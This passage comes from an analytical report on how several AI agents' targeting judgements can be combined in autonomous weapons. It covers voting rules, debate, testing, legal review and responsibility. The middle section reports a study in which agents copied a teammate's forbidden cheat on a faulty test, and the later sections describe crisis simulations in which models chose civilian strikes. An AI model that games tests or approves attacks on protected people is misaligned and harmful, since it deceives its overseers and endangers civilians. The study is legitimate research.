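With independent agents, majority rule produces fewer wrong clearances and fewer missed lawful targets than a single agent. Unanimity nearly eliminates wrong clearances, but the system passes up more than a quarter of lawful targets. Moving from majority to unanimity prevents about 1.2 wrong clearances per 1,000 protected objects and passes up another 243 of every 1,000 lawful targets. If the system meets protected objects and lawful targets equally often, it passes up about 207 lawful targets for each wrong clearance it prevents. If it meets nine protected objects for every lawful target, it passes up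 about 23. LOAC sets no ratio for weighing the two errors, so whoever picks the rule has to judge whether preventing those wrong clearances justifies missing that many lawful targets.

The shared fault might be an old map, used by all three agents, that labels a school as a barracks. Each rule then wrongly clears the 1 percent of objects that the fault affects, plus its usual share of the other 99 percent. Requiring unanimity cannot reduce wrong clearances below 1 percent, even with a hundred agents, because they would all use the same map. With three agents, the unanimity rule's rate of wrong clearances is more than 1,200 times the rate calculated for independent agents.

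Engineers can prevent more wrongful clearances by reducing the faults the agents share than by making the voting rule stricter. If a new source of information halves the shared fault to 0.5 percent, agents deciding by majority wrongly clear about 0.62 percent of protected objects, compared with 1 percent under unanimity with the original fault. They still clear 97.2 percent of lawful targets. Adding a camera that looks at the building would therefore help more than adding a fourth program that reads the map.

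### Experts and weights

Designating one agent makes sense if it is clearly better than the others. Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, simulated 20 autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, that shared yes-or-no judgements about their surroundings. The systems introduced 3 percent new errors when they all adopted the judgement of the one with the best sensors, and 50 percent when they followed the majority. The best rule, by a small margin, was for a system to change its judgement only when two better-equipped systems disagreed with it.

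The simulation put majority voting at a disadvantage because the individual judgements were wrong 52.7 percent of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. The simulation also assumed that better sensors make fewer errors, which gave the experts an advantage.

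It can also be hard to say which agent is the expert. In a worked example by Saidi and colleagues, one car had a larger image of a pedestrian while another covered more of the crossing, so neither ranked above the other. At the bridge, the camera agent can best tell whether a minibus has arrived, and the radio agent may be best able to tell whether the truck belongs to an enemy unit. Designers could let each agent decide the question it is best equipped to answer, but its errors on that question would then go unchecked.

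Weighted scores let every agent contribute but allow strong support to cancel out an objection. If two agents score a target 0.95 and 0.9 and the third, which has detected a bus, scores it 0.1, the average is 0.65, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 attacks.

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), by two researchers at the bank Santander, compares averaging with a veto. Six AI modules, each with its own speciality, such as checking proofs or reducing costs, judged six designs for a computer protocol. All six designs met the fixed technical requirements. When any module could veto a design, the group accepted none. When the group averaged the scores and used a threshold of 0.6, it accepted all six. It accepted two designs under one version of an intermediate rule and three under another. Under that rule, an objection counted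 only if it identified a specific defect that others could check. The objection then blocked the design until the module that raised it accepted an answer or withdrew.

The experiment was a single run and did not involve weapons, but the intermediate rule would suit targeting. An objection such as "There is a minibus beside the truck" is specific and checkable, so it would block the attack until an agent showed that the minibus had left, whereas an unexplained low score would not block it. Designers would still have to exclude some questions from the average, because no amount of military advantage makes a working ambulance a lawful target.

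### The discursive dilemma

So far each agent has cast one vote, for or against the attack. But an attack has to pass several legal tests, and agents could vote on each separately. Suppose agent A has detected rockets on the truck and nobody nearby. Agent B has detected both the rockets and the minibus, and expects excessive harm. Agent C takes the tubes for drainage pipes and has not detected the minibus.

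| Agent | Is it a military objective? | Is the harm not excessive? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but their majority votes accept both conditions for an attack and reject the attack. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). In their example, taken from earlier work on courts, three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it. The judges vote in the same pattern as the three agents, so the defendant is liable if the court counts votes on the two issues, but not if it counts votes on liability.

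If the agents must also decide whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions, each of the three might answer "no" to a different question and "yes" to the other two. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, although all three agents oppose the attack. List and Pettit use the same pattern in an example of three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device.

A better voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all members alike, decide every question in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. Designers must give up one of these properties. The simplest options are to vote only on the conditions and deduce the conclusion, or to vote only on the conclusion.

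The two procedures make different mistakes, as the political theorist List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, explains. When every condition must hold, voting on the conclusion produces fewer false positives, which here are wrong attacks, and more false negatives, which are missed targets. Suppose three independent agents each answer each of two questions correctly 90 percent of the time:

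| Procedure | Attacks when both conditions hold | Attacks when exactly one condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each condition | 94.5% | 2.7% |
| Vote on the attack | 90.5% | 2.3% |

The difference is modest with good agents but grows as they get worse. In List's example, a person judges each of two conditions correctly 65 percent of the time. When both hold, that person recognises this only 42 percent of the time, so a large group voting on the conclusion will almost always wrongly reject it. List also describes how voting on each condition can fail. Experts may know that a space shuttle is unsafe but disagree about which component is faulty. If they vote on each component separately, every component passes and the shuttle flies. Agents that suspect a civilian presence for different reasons could clear an attack in the same way.

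LOAC has no rule for counting votes, and each procedure has arguments in its favor. Voting on the conditions follows the structure of the law, which sets separate tests. It also records the result on each test, so a reviewer can see that the vote on harm was close. An agent that is weak on one question can still contribute to another.

The case for voting on the attack seems stronger. A commander must be satisfied on all the tests together, and in this example only agent A is. Agent C's vote on harm is also suspect because, as Sari pointed out about verification, the proportionality rule concerns only attacks on military objectives, and agent C does not think the truck is one. If that vote does not count, A and B are tied on harm and there is no majority. Voting on the attack need not weaken the record either, because the system can store each agent's answers to the separate questions. Any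 attack that most agents clear outright will also have a majority on each condition, but an attack can have a majority on each condition without most agents clearing it.

### Debate between language models

Agents based on language models can exchange arguments before they decide. This could resolve a conflict caused by an overlooked fact or clause, if the agents can reach agreement at all. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether agents can agree, using a task that gave them nothing to argue about. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, the agents proposed numbers with reasons, read one another's proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and every agent then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

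Of 600 runs without a hostile agent, only 41.6 percent succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with 16. Most failed runs reached no agreement in time, rather than agreeing on an invalid number. Warning the larger model, Qwen3-14B, that malicious agents might be present cut its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, even though there were none. Both models were small, and the larger succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs against 15.8 percent for the smaller, Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the best current models would do better. Even so, there is little reason to let agents negotiate a result when an ordinary program can count their votes. If designers use debate, they have to decide what the weapon does when the debate runs out of time.

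Legal questions are a fairer test of whether debate improves answers. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models articles of Japan's Civil Code and asked whether a statement followed from them. The 264 yes-or-no questions came from three years of a competition. In the debates, three copies of a model played different experts. They either argued until they agreed, with a two-thirds majority as a fallback, or discussed the question for a fixed number of rounds and then voted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three years.

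| Model | One agent | Debate until agreement | Debate, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.9 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Debate helped the two mid-ranked models, did not help the best one, and made the weakest one worse. A single Qwen3-30B agent that saw a few worked examples achieved part of the gain with less computation, scoring 83.5 percent.

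The transcripts show how debate can help or harm. In one case, a single agent read the main clause of an article and missed the exception, which a debating agent then pointed out. Catching such omissions would be valuable with ROE, which often consist of a prohibition and a list of exceptions. In another case, all three agents answered correctly in the first round, but one then raised a false objection, the other two accepted it, and the group changed to the wrong answer. In tests on Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell with more rounds and rose slightly with more agents. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend stopping as soon as the agents agree.

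Disagreement between the agents was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. For the mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70 percent of the time, while split votes, about a quarter of the total, were right 48 percent of the time, which is no better than chance on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. But every method failed on 17 to 24 percent of the questions, mostly because the answer depended on legal knowledge that was not in the supplied text. The agents all lacked that knowledge and agreed on the same wrong answer. This rate of shared error is much higher than the 1 percent in the calculation above, though these questions were harder for the models than recognising a truck.

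These questions had official answers. Debate might reveal that the ROE contain an exception for vehicles on the bridge, but it cannot settle whether oil for export is a military objective, because states disagree. The agents also need to be free to share their evidence. Ko and Jin (2026), in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, imagine household devices trying to decide whether a teenager is depressed. The phone and the bed reach opposite conclusions, each with 90 percent confidence, but privacy rules prevent them from sharing their data with each other. The other devices split, and the group stays deadlocked for days. Allied agents could deadlock in the same way if one country's evidence is too secret to pass to the other.

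### Agents that copy one another

The advantage of voting depends on the agents' independence, and they lose some of that independence when they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents wrote code that had to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. Correct code failed the faulty test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

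In the main comparison, 94 percent of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent when the record showed only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

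The tasks involved only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Copying a forbidden trick is also different from adopting a colleague's honest mistake about a truck. But the results are good evidence that an agent's answer can depend heavily on what it has seen other agents do, even when that conflicts with its instructions.

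Even partial copying between agents makes a vote much less reliable. In the earlier example, three agents each wrongly clear 2 percent of protected objects. Suppose that when agent A clears an object, B and C each copy its answer half the time and otherwise judge for themselves. A majority then wrongly clears about 1.6 percent of protected objects instead of 0.12 percent. If clearance must be unanimous, the figure rises from 0.0008 percent to about 0.52 percent, a 650-fold increase. Someone who saw only the three votes could not tell that anything was wrong.

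Designers can reduce copying by making each agent record its judgement before it sees the others'. The agents can then exchange evidence and vote again, and the system can keep both results. They still need to communicate, since an agent that has detected the minibus must tell the others. In Vaid's experiments, one warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. A note above an honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference. The effect of a warning about civilians may likewise depend on where the other agents receive it.

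### Whether disagreement is doubt

If one agent classifies a person as a civilian and two do not, the attacker may have to treat that person as a civilian under the treaty rule on doubt. The rule does not mention machines, so whether it applies depends on what counts as "doubt" when software makes the judgements.

The argument for protection starts from the ordinary meaning of "doubt". If three analysts studied the same film and one concluded that the people at the truck were builders, most of us would call that a case of doubt. The same seems to hold when the analysts are programs that the army considered good enough to use. The split votes on the Civil Code questions were right no more often than a coin toss, which suggests that disagreement can mean the system has reached the limits of its competence. Treating disagreement as doubt would also protect people who would otherwise be killed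 by mistake.

The opposing view is that doubt exists only if the person deciding still has it after weighing the available information, of which a dissenting vote is only part. The American manual partly supports this view. According to a footnote in the manual, quoted in a Lieber Institute commentary, the presumption of civilian status does not subject combat to "complex rules of evidence such as those applied in legal proceedings". A fixed rule that one dissent equals doubt would be such a rule.

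Such a rule would also make legal protection depend on how the system is built. Ten agents disagree about the same scene far more often than two, and a system with one agent produces no disagreement. An army could then reduce its legal doubt by removing agents, although an attacker who discards a useful source of information has probably not done everything feasible to verify the target. An enemy could also create doubt by fooling the weakest agent.

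The calculation partly supports the sceptics. With the error rates used above, a two-to-one vote for attack is about 207 times as likely if the target is lawful as if it is protected. If the probability that the target was lawful started at 30 percent, that vote would raise it to 98.9 percent, and a two-to-one vote against attack would lower it to about 17 percent. A disagreement among three agents can therefore leave very little doubt that the target is lawful, or a great deal.

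When the calculation includes the shared fault, a unanimous vote to attack is only about 73 times likelier if the target is lawful than if it is not, while a two-to-one vote to attack is about 209 times likelier. The split vote is stronger evidence that the target is lawful because the fault would have misled all three agents, so a dissent rules it out. An attacker who looked for errors only when the agents disagreed would therefore miss the cases in which they all rely on the same outdated map.

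The rule is also limited to the status of people and the use of objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. A dispute between agents over the status of the two people at the bridge could trigger it, but a dispute over whether the expected harm is excessive or whether an ally's caveat applies could not. A flatbed truck that both soldiers and builders use may not count as "normally dedicated" to civilian purposes.

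A dissent about someone's status is probably best read as evidence of doubt, which the attacker has to examine before going ahead. If the dissenting agent had a blurred image from minute 8 and a clear one has since arrived, the doubt may be gone. If it has detected children, or nobody can find out why it dissented, the attacker should treat the doubt as real. Disagreement therefore adds work, because somebody has to examine each dissent.

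### Referral to a person

Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending split votes to a human expert and letting the system handle unanimous ones. This may be sensible in law offices, but in targeting it would miss the errors that all the agents make. Suppose the three agents, with their shared fault, examine 900 protected vehicles and 100 lawful targets. They split over about 79 vehicles, of which 52 are protected, and a careful person could catch every mistake among those. They also unanimously clear about 73 lawful targets and nine protected vehicles for attack, and the person sees none of these. About one in nine attacks made on a unanimous vote would hit a protected vehicle. To catch such errors, a person has to review unanimous clearances too, at least where civilians are likely to be present.

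Time is often the tightest limit on referral. In the bridge case, the minibus arrives at minute 9 and the munition at minute 10. Suppose the agents need five seconds to register their disagreement, the link takes five seconds each way, and the munition can no longer turn away in its last 15 seconds. The person then has 30 seconds to understand the scene and answer, if no other question is ahead in the queue. A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide about the Tornado and decided wrongly. Referral works much better before launch, or with a munition that can circle while it waits. If the person cannot realistically answer in time, the system's default action determines the outcome.

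To use those 30 seconds well, the person needs to see what the agents disagree about. A message such as "The camera showed a minibus beside the truck four seconds ago; the other two agents cannot detect vehicles" makes the problem clear immediately, while "two for, one against" is of little help. The display should also show the images, the age of each source and any source that several agents share. If the obstacle is a treaty or a national caveat, the display should name it. It should also show how much time remains and what the system will do if the person doesn't answer.

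Even a well-informed person may defer to the machine, especially when time is short and it has usually been right. If an operator always sides with the majority of agents, referring the conflict to that operator has the same result as a majority vote but takes longer. In the split votes on the Civil Code, that operator would have been wrong about half the time. Designers can show the operator the evidence and ask for a judgement before revealing the votes, but the bridge case does not allow time for this. Designers should also make refusing as easy as approving, because tired operators will approve too often if approving takes one key and refusing requires a written report.

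Communications may also fail before the person answers. As with a swarm, treating silence as refusal is the safest default for civilians, although an enemy can exploit it by jamming. A commander might let a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles without an answer, because the crew could die waiting and there may be no civilians within range. The case for firing without an answer is much weaker for a munition that searches for trucks to attack on a public road. An approval should also expire after a short time, so that one given at minute 5 no longer counts at minute 9.

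Once a munition is in the air, refusing to strike still requires action. If the link fails, the munition can circle until contact returns, but if its fuel runs low first, it needs somewhere harmless to come down. Somebody has to choose that place before launch and check that it is still empty.

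## Testing, legal review and responsibility

A commander who sends out several agents needs to know before launch how often they will disagree and what their combination rule will then do. Engineers can find out much of this by testing. Lawyers then have to decide, based on the results, whether the weapon is lawful to use. If an attack goes wrong, investigators will ask what the tests had shown and who knew the results.

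### The legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state chooses its own procedure and need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since 1974.

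Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. An army rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it, because the review covers the weapon's normal use and the soldier is responsible for the shot. An autonomous weapon does part of the target verification itself, so reviewers also have to examine how well it does this.

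Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, say an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully only if its users can reliably foresee its effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to the people responsible. They found no general answer in LOAC to how much human involvement this requires. States disagree about whether the law demands human judgement, so two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon from the same test results.

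### Testing under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Testers must show that the hardware and software work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Testers must repeat the tests if the system's operating state changes, for instance through learning.

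Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and many supervised systems that defend bases and ships. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. It is unclear how often the review has been used. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, according to a 2023 Breaking Defense report.

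Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy. A change of orders could then turn a weapon that is exempt from senior approval into one that needs it, with no change to its software. Testing such a weapon in its most autonomous mode would be safer.

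These rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon also wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers cannot set their own limits, more depends on the government's legal review.

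### Context, updates and other agents

A review of a rifle can stay valid for decades because the rifle stays the same. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon can usually reach only a conditional conclusion. They might approve one software version of a munition for use against naval radars at sea, for up to forty minutes, with three named agents and a unanimity rule. That approval would be little evidence that the same munition could be used lawfully over a valley road.

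Updates can make a review out of date. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the American law professor Chris Jenks describes a weapon that adds to its library of targets after the review, by learning from radar images while it circles. An enemy could use decoys to corrupt what it learns. Jenks adds that armed forces may want some unpredictability, because predictable weapons are easier to counter. Reviewers could hardly approve target classes that a weapon had not yet learned, but they could still approve a learning weapon if it had limits that learning could not alter, such as a fixed list of target classes.

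The other agents in a system are part of the context too. A new camera program can change which attacks the system carries out, even if the radio and records agents stay the same. Five agents with three possible versions each make 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Nobody is likely to test them all, so the army would have to approve a few combinations and block the rest. When two allied states' agents work together, each state may review only its own agents, so neither reviews the combined system.

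CSIS wants the directive to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, including software that directs weapons from elsewhere. Otherwise, reviewers might approve a drone and a launcher separately and never examine the program that passes targets between them. CSIS also wants the United States to build such software faster, but its argument for covering it follows from the directive's own wording. The broadest version of the proposal would include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that plans fuel deliveries. A narrower test would be whether changing an agent's answer can change whether the system fires, which engineers can check by altering the answer in a simulation.

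### A test of agreement

To find out how often agents disagree, testers should give them all the same cases and record each agent's answer before it sees the others'. Testers should run each case several times with each agent, so that they do not mistake random variation in one agent's answers for a difference between two agents.

Testers can find the cause of a disagreement by changing one fact at a time. At the bridge, they might start with a truck carrying rockets and nobody else nearby. They could then replace the rockets with drainage pipes, add a minibus, move the minibus 50 metres away, or make one picture two minutes old. If two agents disagree only when the minibus is there, the testers can tell both agents how many passengers it has. If the agents then agree, one of them had probably missed the minibus or miscounted its passengers. If they still disagree, they probably treat civilian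 harm differently.

Testing can reveal some errors even when nobody knows the right legal answer. If an agent refuses to clear an attack, adding civilians to the scenario and changing nothing else should never lead it to clear the attack. An agent that fails this check has a fault.

Several lawyers should also judge each case independently, so that testers can report the disputed cases separately. If the lawyers agree that an attack would be unlawful, an agent that clears it is wrong. If they disagree, as they would about whether oil for export is a lawful target, testers can check only whether the agents use the same reading of the law. The government still has to choose a reading and put it in the ROE, or have the agents refer such cases to a person.

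The results also need careful counting. Suppose two agents judge 100 cases:

| | B clears | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clears | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A refuses | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 percent of the cases, but much of this agreement comes from how often both refuse. If each agent ignored the facts and cleared 15 percent of cases at random, they would still agree 74.5 percent of the time (0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

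*kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

At least one agent clears 20 of the targets, but both clear only 10, so half the targets cleared by either agent are disputed. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows this share directly. If the testers added 900 easy cases that both agents refuse, agreement would rise to 99 percent and kappa to 0.66, but half the cleared targets would still be disputed. A test report should therefore include this share as well as agreement and kappa. The two agents also clear the same number of targets, so comparing only their totals would show no difference between them.

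### How many trials

A system that makes no errors in ten trials could still have a high error rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 trials without an error. With an error rate of exactly 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. If one error occurs, testers need about 475 trials in all. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

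These figures hold only if the trials are independent and the conditions are like those of the mission. Three hundred pictures of one truck on a sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. If testers want the same assurance for every combination of three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain, they need 60 sets of 300 trials, or 18,000 in all. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but it can include only the conditions its designers thought of.

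### Simulated crises

Few tests of weapons in service are public, but researchers have published tests of language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, reports 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models that have since been superseded. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country could choose three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station.

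| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other two models to strike a civilian target at least once in a run. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed significantly from each other in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets.

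The percentages describe whole runs, each with up to 252 actions (six countries, three actions, 14 turns). Even for LLaMA-3.1, civilian strikes made up only about 1.4 percent of the possible actions. They were also concentrated in certain runs, with an average of roughly five per affected run for every model. The models therefore differed much more in how often a run included a civilian strike than in how many strikes such a run contained. The agents received a summary of one another's moves, so retaliation or imitation may explain the concentration, but the averages cannot show which.

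Harm also grew as the crises went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the deaths expected from each type of civilian or dual-use strike, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one decision would have missed this increase. However, half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison.

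### WARBENCH

A larger test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in March 2026. It gave nine models 136 text scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed, and required them to propose a course of action. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints in the scenarios that a model's proposals respected. Five of the models also ran in a mode that made them reason explicitly before answering.

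| Model | Compliance | Compliance with explicit reasoning | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | – | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | – | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | – | 1.5% |
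| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | – | 1.5% |

Explicit reasoning raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Models that identified more of the legal constraints also complied more often, which suggests that many violations began with missing a constraint. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. The large commercial models made subtler mistakes, for instance about proportionality.

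Across all models, 38 percent of the violations involved disproportionate force, 27 percent attacks on protected sites, 19 percent indiscriminate attacks on civilians, 11 percent restricted weapons, and 5 percent other breaches. Specialists disagree most about disproportionate force, the largest category. Three military lawyers had turned principles such as proportionality into checklists, so the score partly measures agreement with those lawyers.

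Other language models then applied the checklists. In 27 sample cases, judge models agreed with human experts 88.9 percent of the time on average with a checklist and 71.1 percent without one. An error rate of about one in nine is large compared with the 3.5-point gap between the two best models. A majority vote among three judges should reduce such errors, but all three were among the nine models tested, so they also graded their own answers.

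The small models are the ones that might fit on a munition, and engineers often compress them further to save memory. When Li and colleagues stored each number in 4 bits instead of 16, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent, and the other two small models lost more than 20 percentage points each. A legal review of the uncompressed model would therefore provide very little evidence about how the version on the weapon behaves.

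Missing or contradictory information made the models' decisions worse. The best model's quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 percent of the sentences, to 0.52 when they removed 60 percent, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40 percent of the information with contradictory reports. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction instead of becoming more cautious, so two agents in the same system might pick different reports. The score covers choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of the attacker's own troops, so it does not show whether the decisions also became less lawful.

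Even a perfect result on 136 scenarios, with one decision in each, would show only that the error rate was below about 2.2 percent. Both studies also tested language models on written descriptions, which is much easier than targeting in one respect, because the models did not have to recognise objects such as a truck in the rain. Military developers might train their models further or constrain them with fixed rules, so the scores do not predict how a fielded system would behave.

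The averages also don't show how often two models would disagree about the same attack. If Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had faced the same constraints, their scores of 92 and 85 percent would mean that one complied and the other didn't on between 7 and 23 percent of those constraints. That range is approximate because they refused different numbers of scenarios. Two models can also have the same compliance score and still disagree, because one can refuse a lawful attack that the other carries out, and refusing is not a violation. In Drinkall's simulations, each run developed differently after the first turn, so the models were soon facing different situations. Measuring disagreement would require publishing each model's answer to each case.

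### Who answers for a wrong attack

Suppose the camera agent at the bridge reports the minibus, the other two agents outvote it, and the munition kills the passengers. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. The victims must show a violation, such as a failure to take feasible precautions, and find a court or commission with jurisdiction over the state. They don't have to identify the officer or programmer at fault, and disagreement among the agents is not a defence for the state.

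Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. The Protocol treats an unlawful attack on civilians as a grave breach only if the attacker acted wilfully, and the Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who saw the camera's warning and let the munition continue might meet these standards if the expected harm was clearly excessive. An officer who never saw the warning probably would not, though their own country's military law may punish carelessness.

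Commanders can also be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they should have known about them and failed to prevent them. Jenks applies this idea to a commander whose AI weapon has mistaken a school for a command post. If the commander knows this and sends the weapon out again without correcting the fault, the next mistake is foreseeable. But software cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor might have to charge the commander for deciding to send the weapon out again.

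But other people may have made the decisive choice before the commander received the weapon. Jenks points out that its developers built in a tolerance for risk, which may not match the commander's. For the minibus, the decisive choice may have been to use majority voting on a public road when only one agent could detect vehicles. The official who approved that rule could have predicted the result without knowing anything about this truck. Jenks discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn to hold testers criminally liable if they knew or should have known of such a danger and could have reduced it. This would apply to the right people, but it would probably need new law, because "should have known" falls short of the intent that most war crimes require. It might also tempt testers to look less hard for dangers, unless failing to look was itself an offence.

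### Whether responsibility disappears

Some critics argue that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame, because the programmer did not choose the target, the commander did not know what the weapon would do, the operator had no time to intervene, and nobody can punish a machine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The gap seems to widen when several agents act together, because each may have worked as designed while their combined actions killed civilians. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) asks who resolves a conflict between one organisation's agents, and what chain of command exists among them. It notes that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for the action.

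Jenks replies that the law has never required someone to be found guilty for every death. He imagines an aircraft crew and an AI weapon that each mistake a school for a command post. If the crew's mistake was reasonable, nobody goes to prison for it, and he asks why the machine's mistake should be different. The strike on the school in Minab also shows that an army can leave responsibility unsettled for months even when people, not an autonomous weapon, chose the target.

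The comparison is imperfect because a software fault can repeat in every copy of a weapon, whereas one crew's mistake usually affects one mission. Holding nobody criminally responsible for the first accident is reasonable only if the army then grounds the other copies until it understands the fault. It is also hard to call an accident unforeseeable when tests have measured the error rate. A weapon that wrongly approves attacks on 1 percent of the protected objects it examines has a 99 percent chance of approving at least one such attack after examining 500 of them.

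Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about civil liability, which usually requires foreseeing only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. On that view, an agent's unpredictability is a risk its owner accepted. They are promoting their own system for registering agents, but this argument does not depend on it. The argument applies only partly to criminal law, because every weapon sometimes errs, and knowing that some attack will go wrong is different from knowing that a particular attack will.

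The critics are therefore right that there may be nobody to convict of a crime, but the state remains responsible for any violation. People also chose the thresholds, the combination rule and the mission. The greater danger is that nobody will be able to prove which of those choices caused the attack.

### Records

An investigator would need different records for different failures:

| What went wrong | Records that would show it | Whose decision to examine first |
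|---|---|---|
| An agent used an old picture or map | The date and origin of each input | Staff who maintain the data |
| A threshold was too low for the mission | The settings in force and their approval | The official who approved them |
| The majority outvoted a correct warning | Each agent's answer before the vote, and the combination rule | Whoever chose the rule for the mission |
| One agent copied another | Every message between agents, with times | The designers of the system |
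| The operator never saw the warning | A copy of the operator's display | The designers of the display |
| The operator saw it and went ahead | The display, the time left and the reply | The operator and the commander |
| The software differed from the approved version | Version numbers and the conditions of the legal review | Whoever released the update |

The records should also include the ROE and any national caveats each agent was using, so that investigators can tell whether a dissent was about the facts or the rules.

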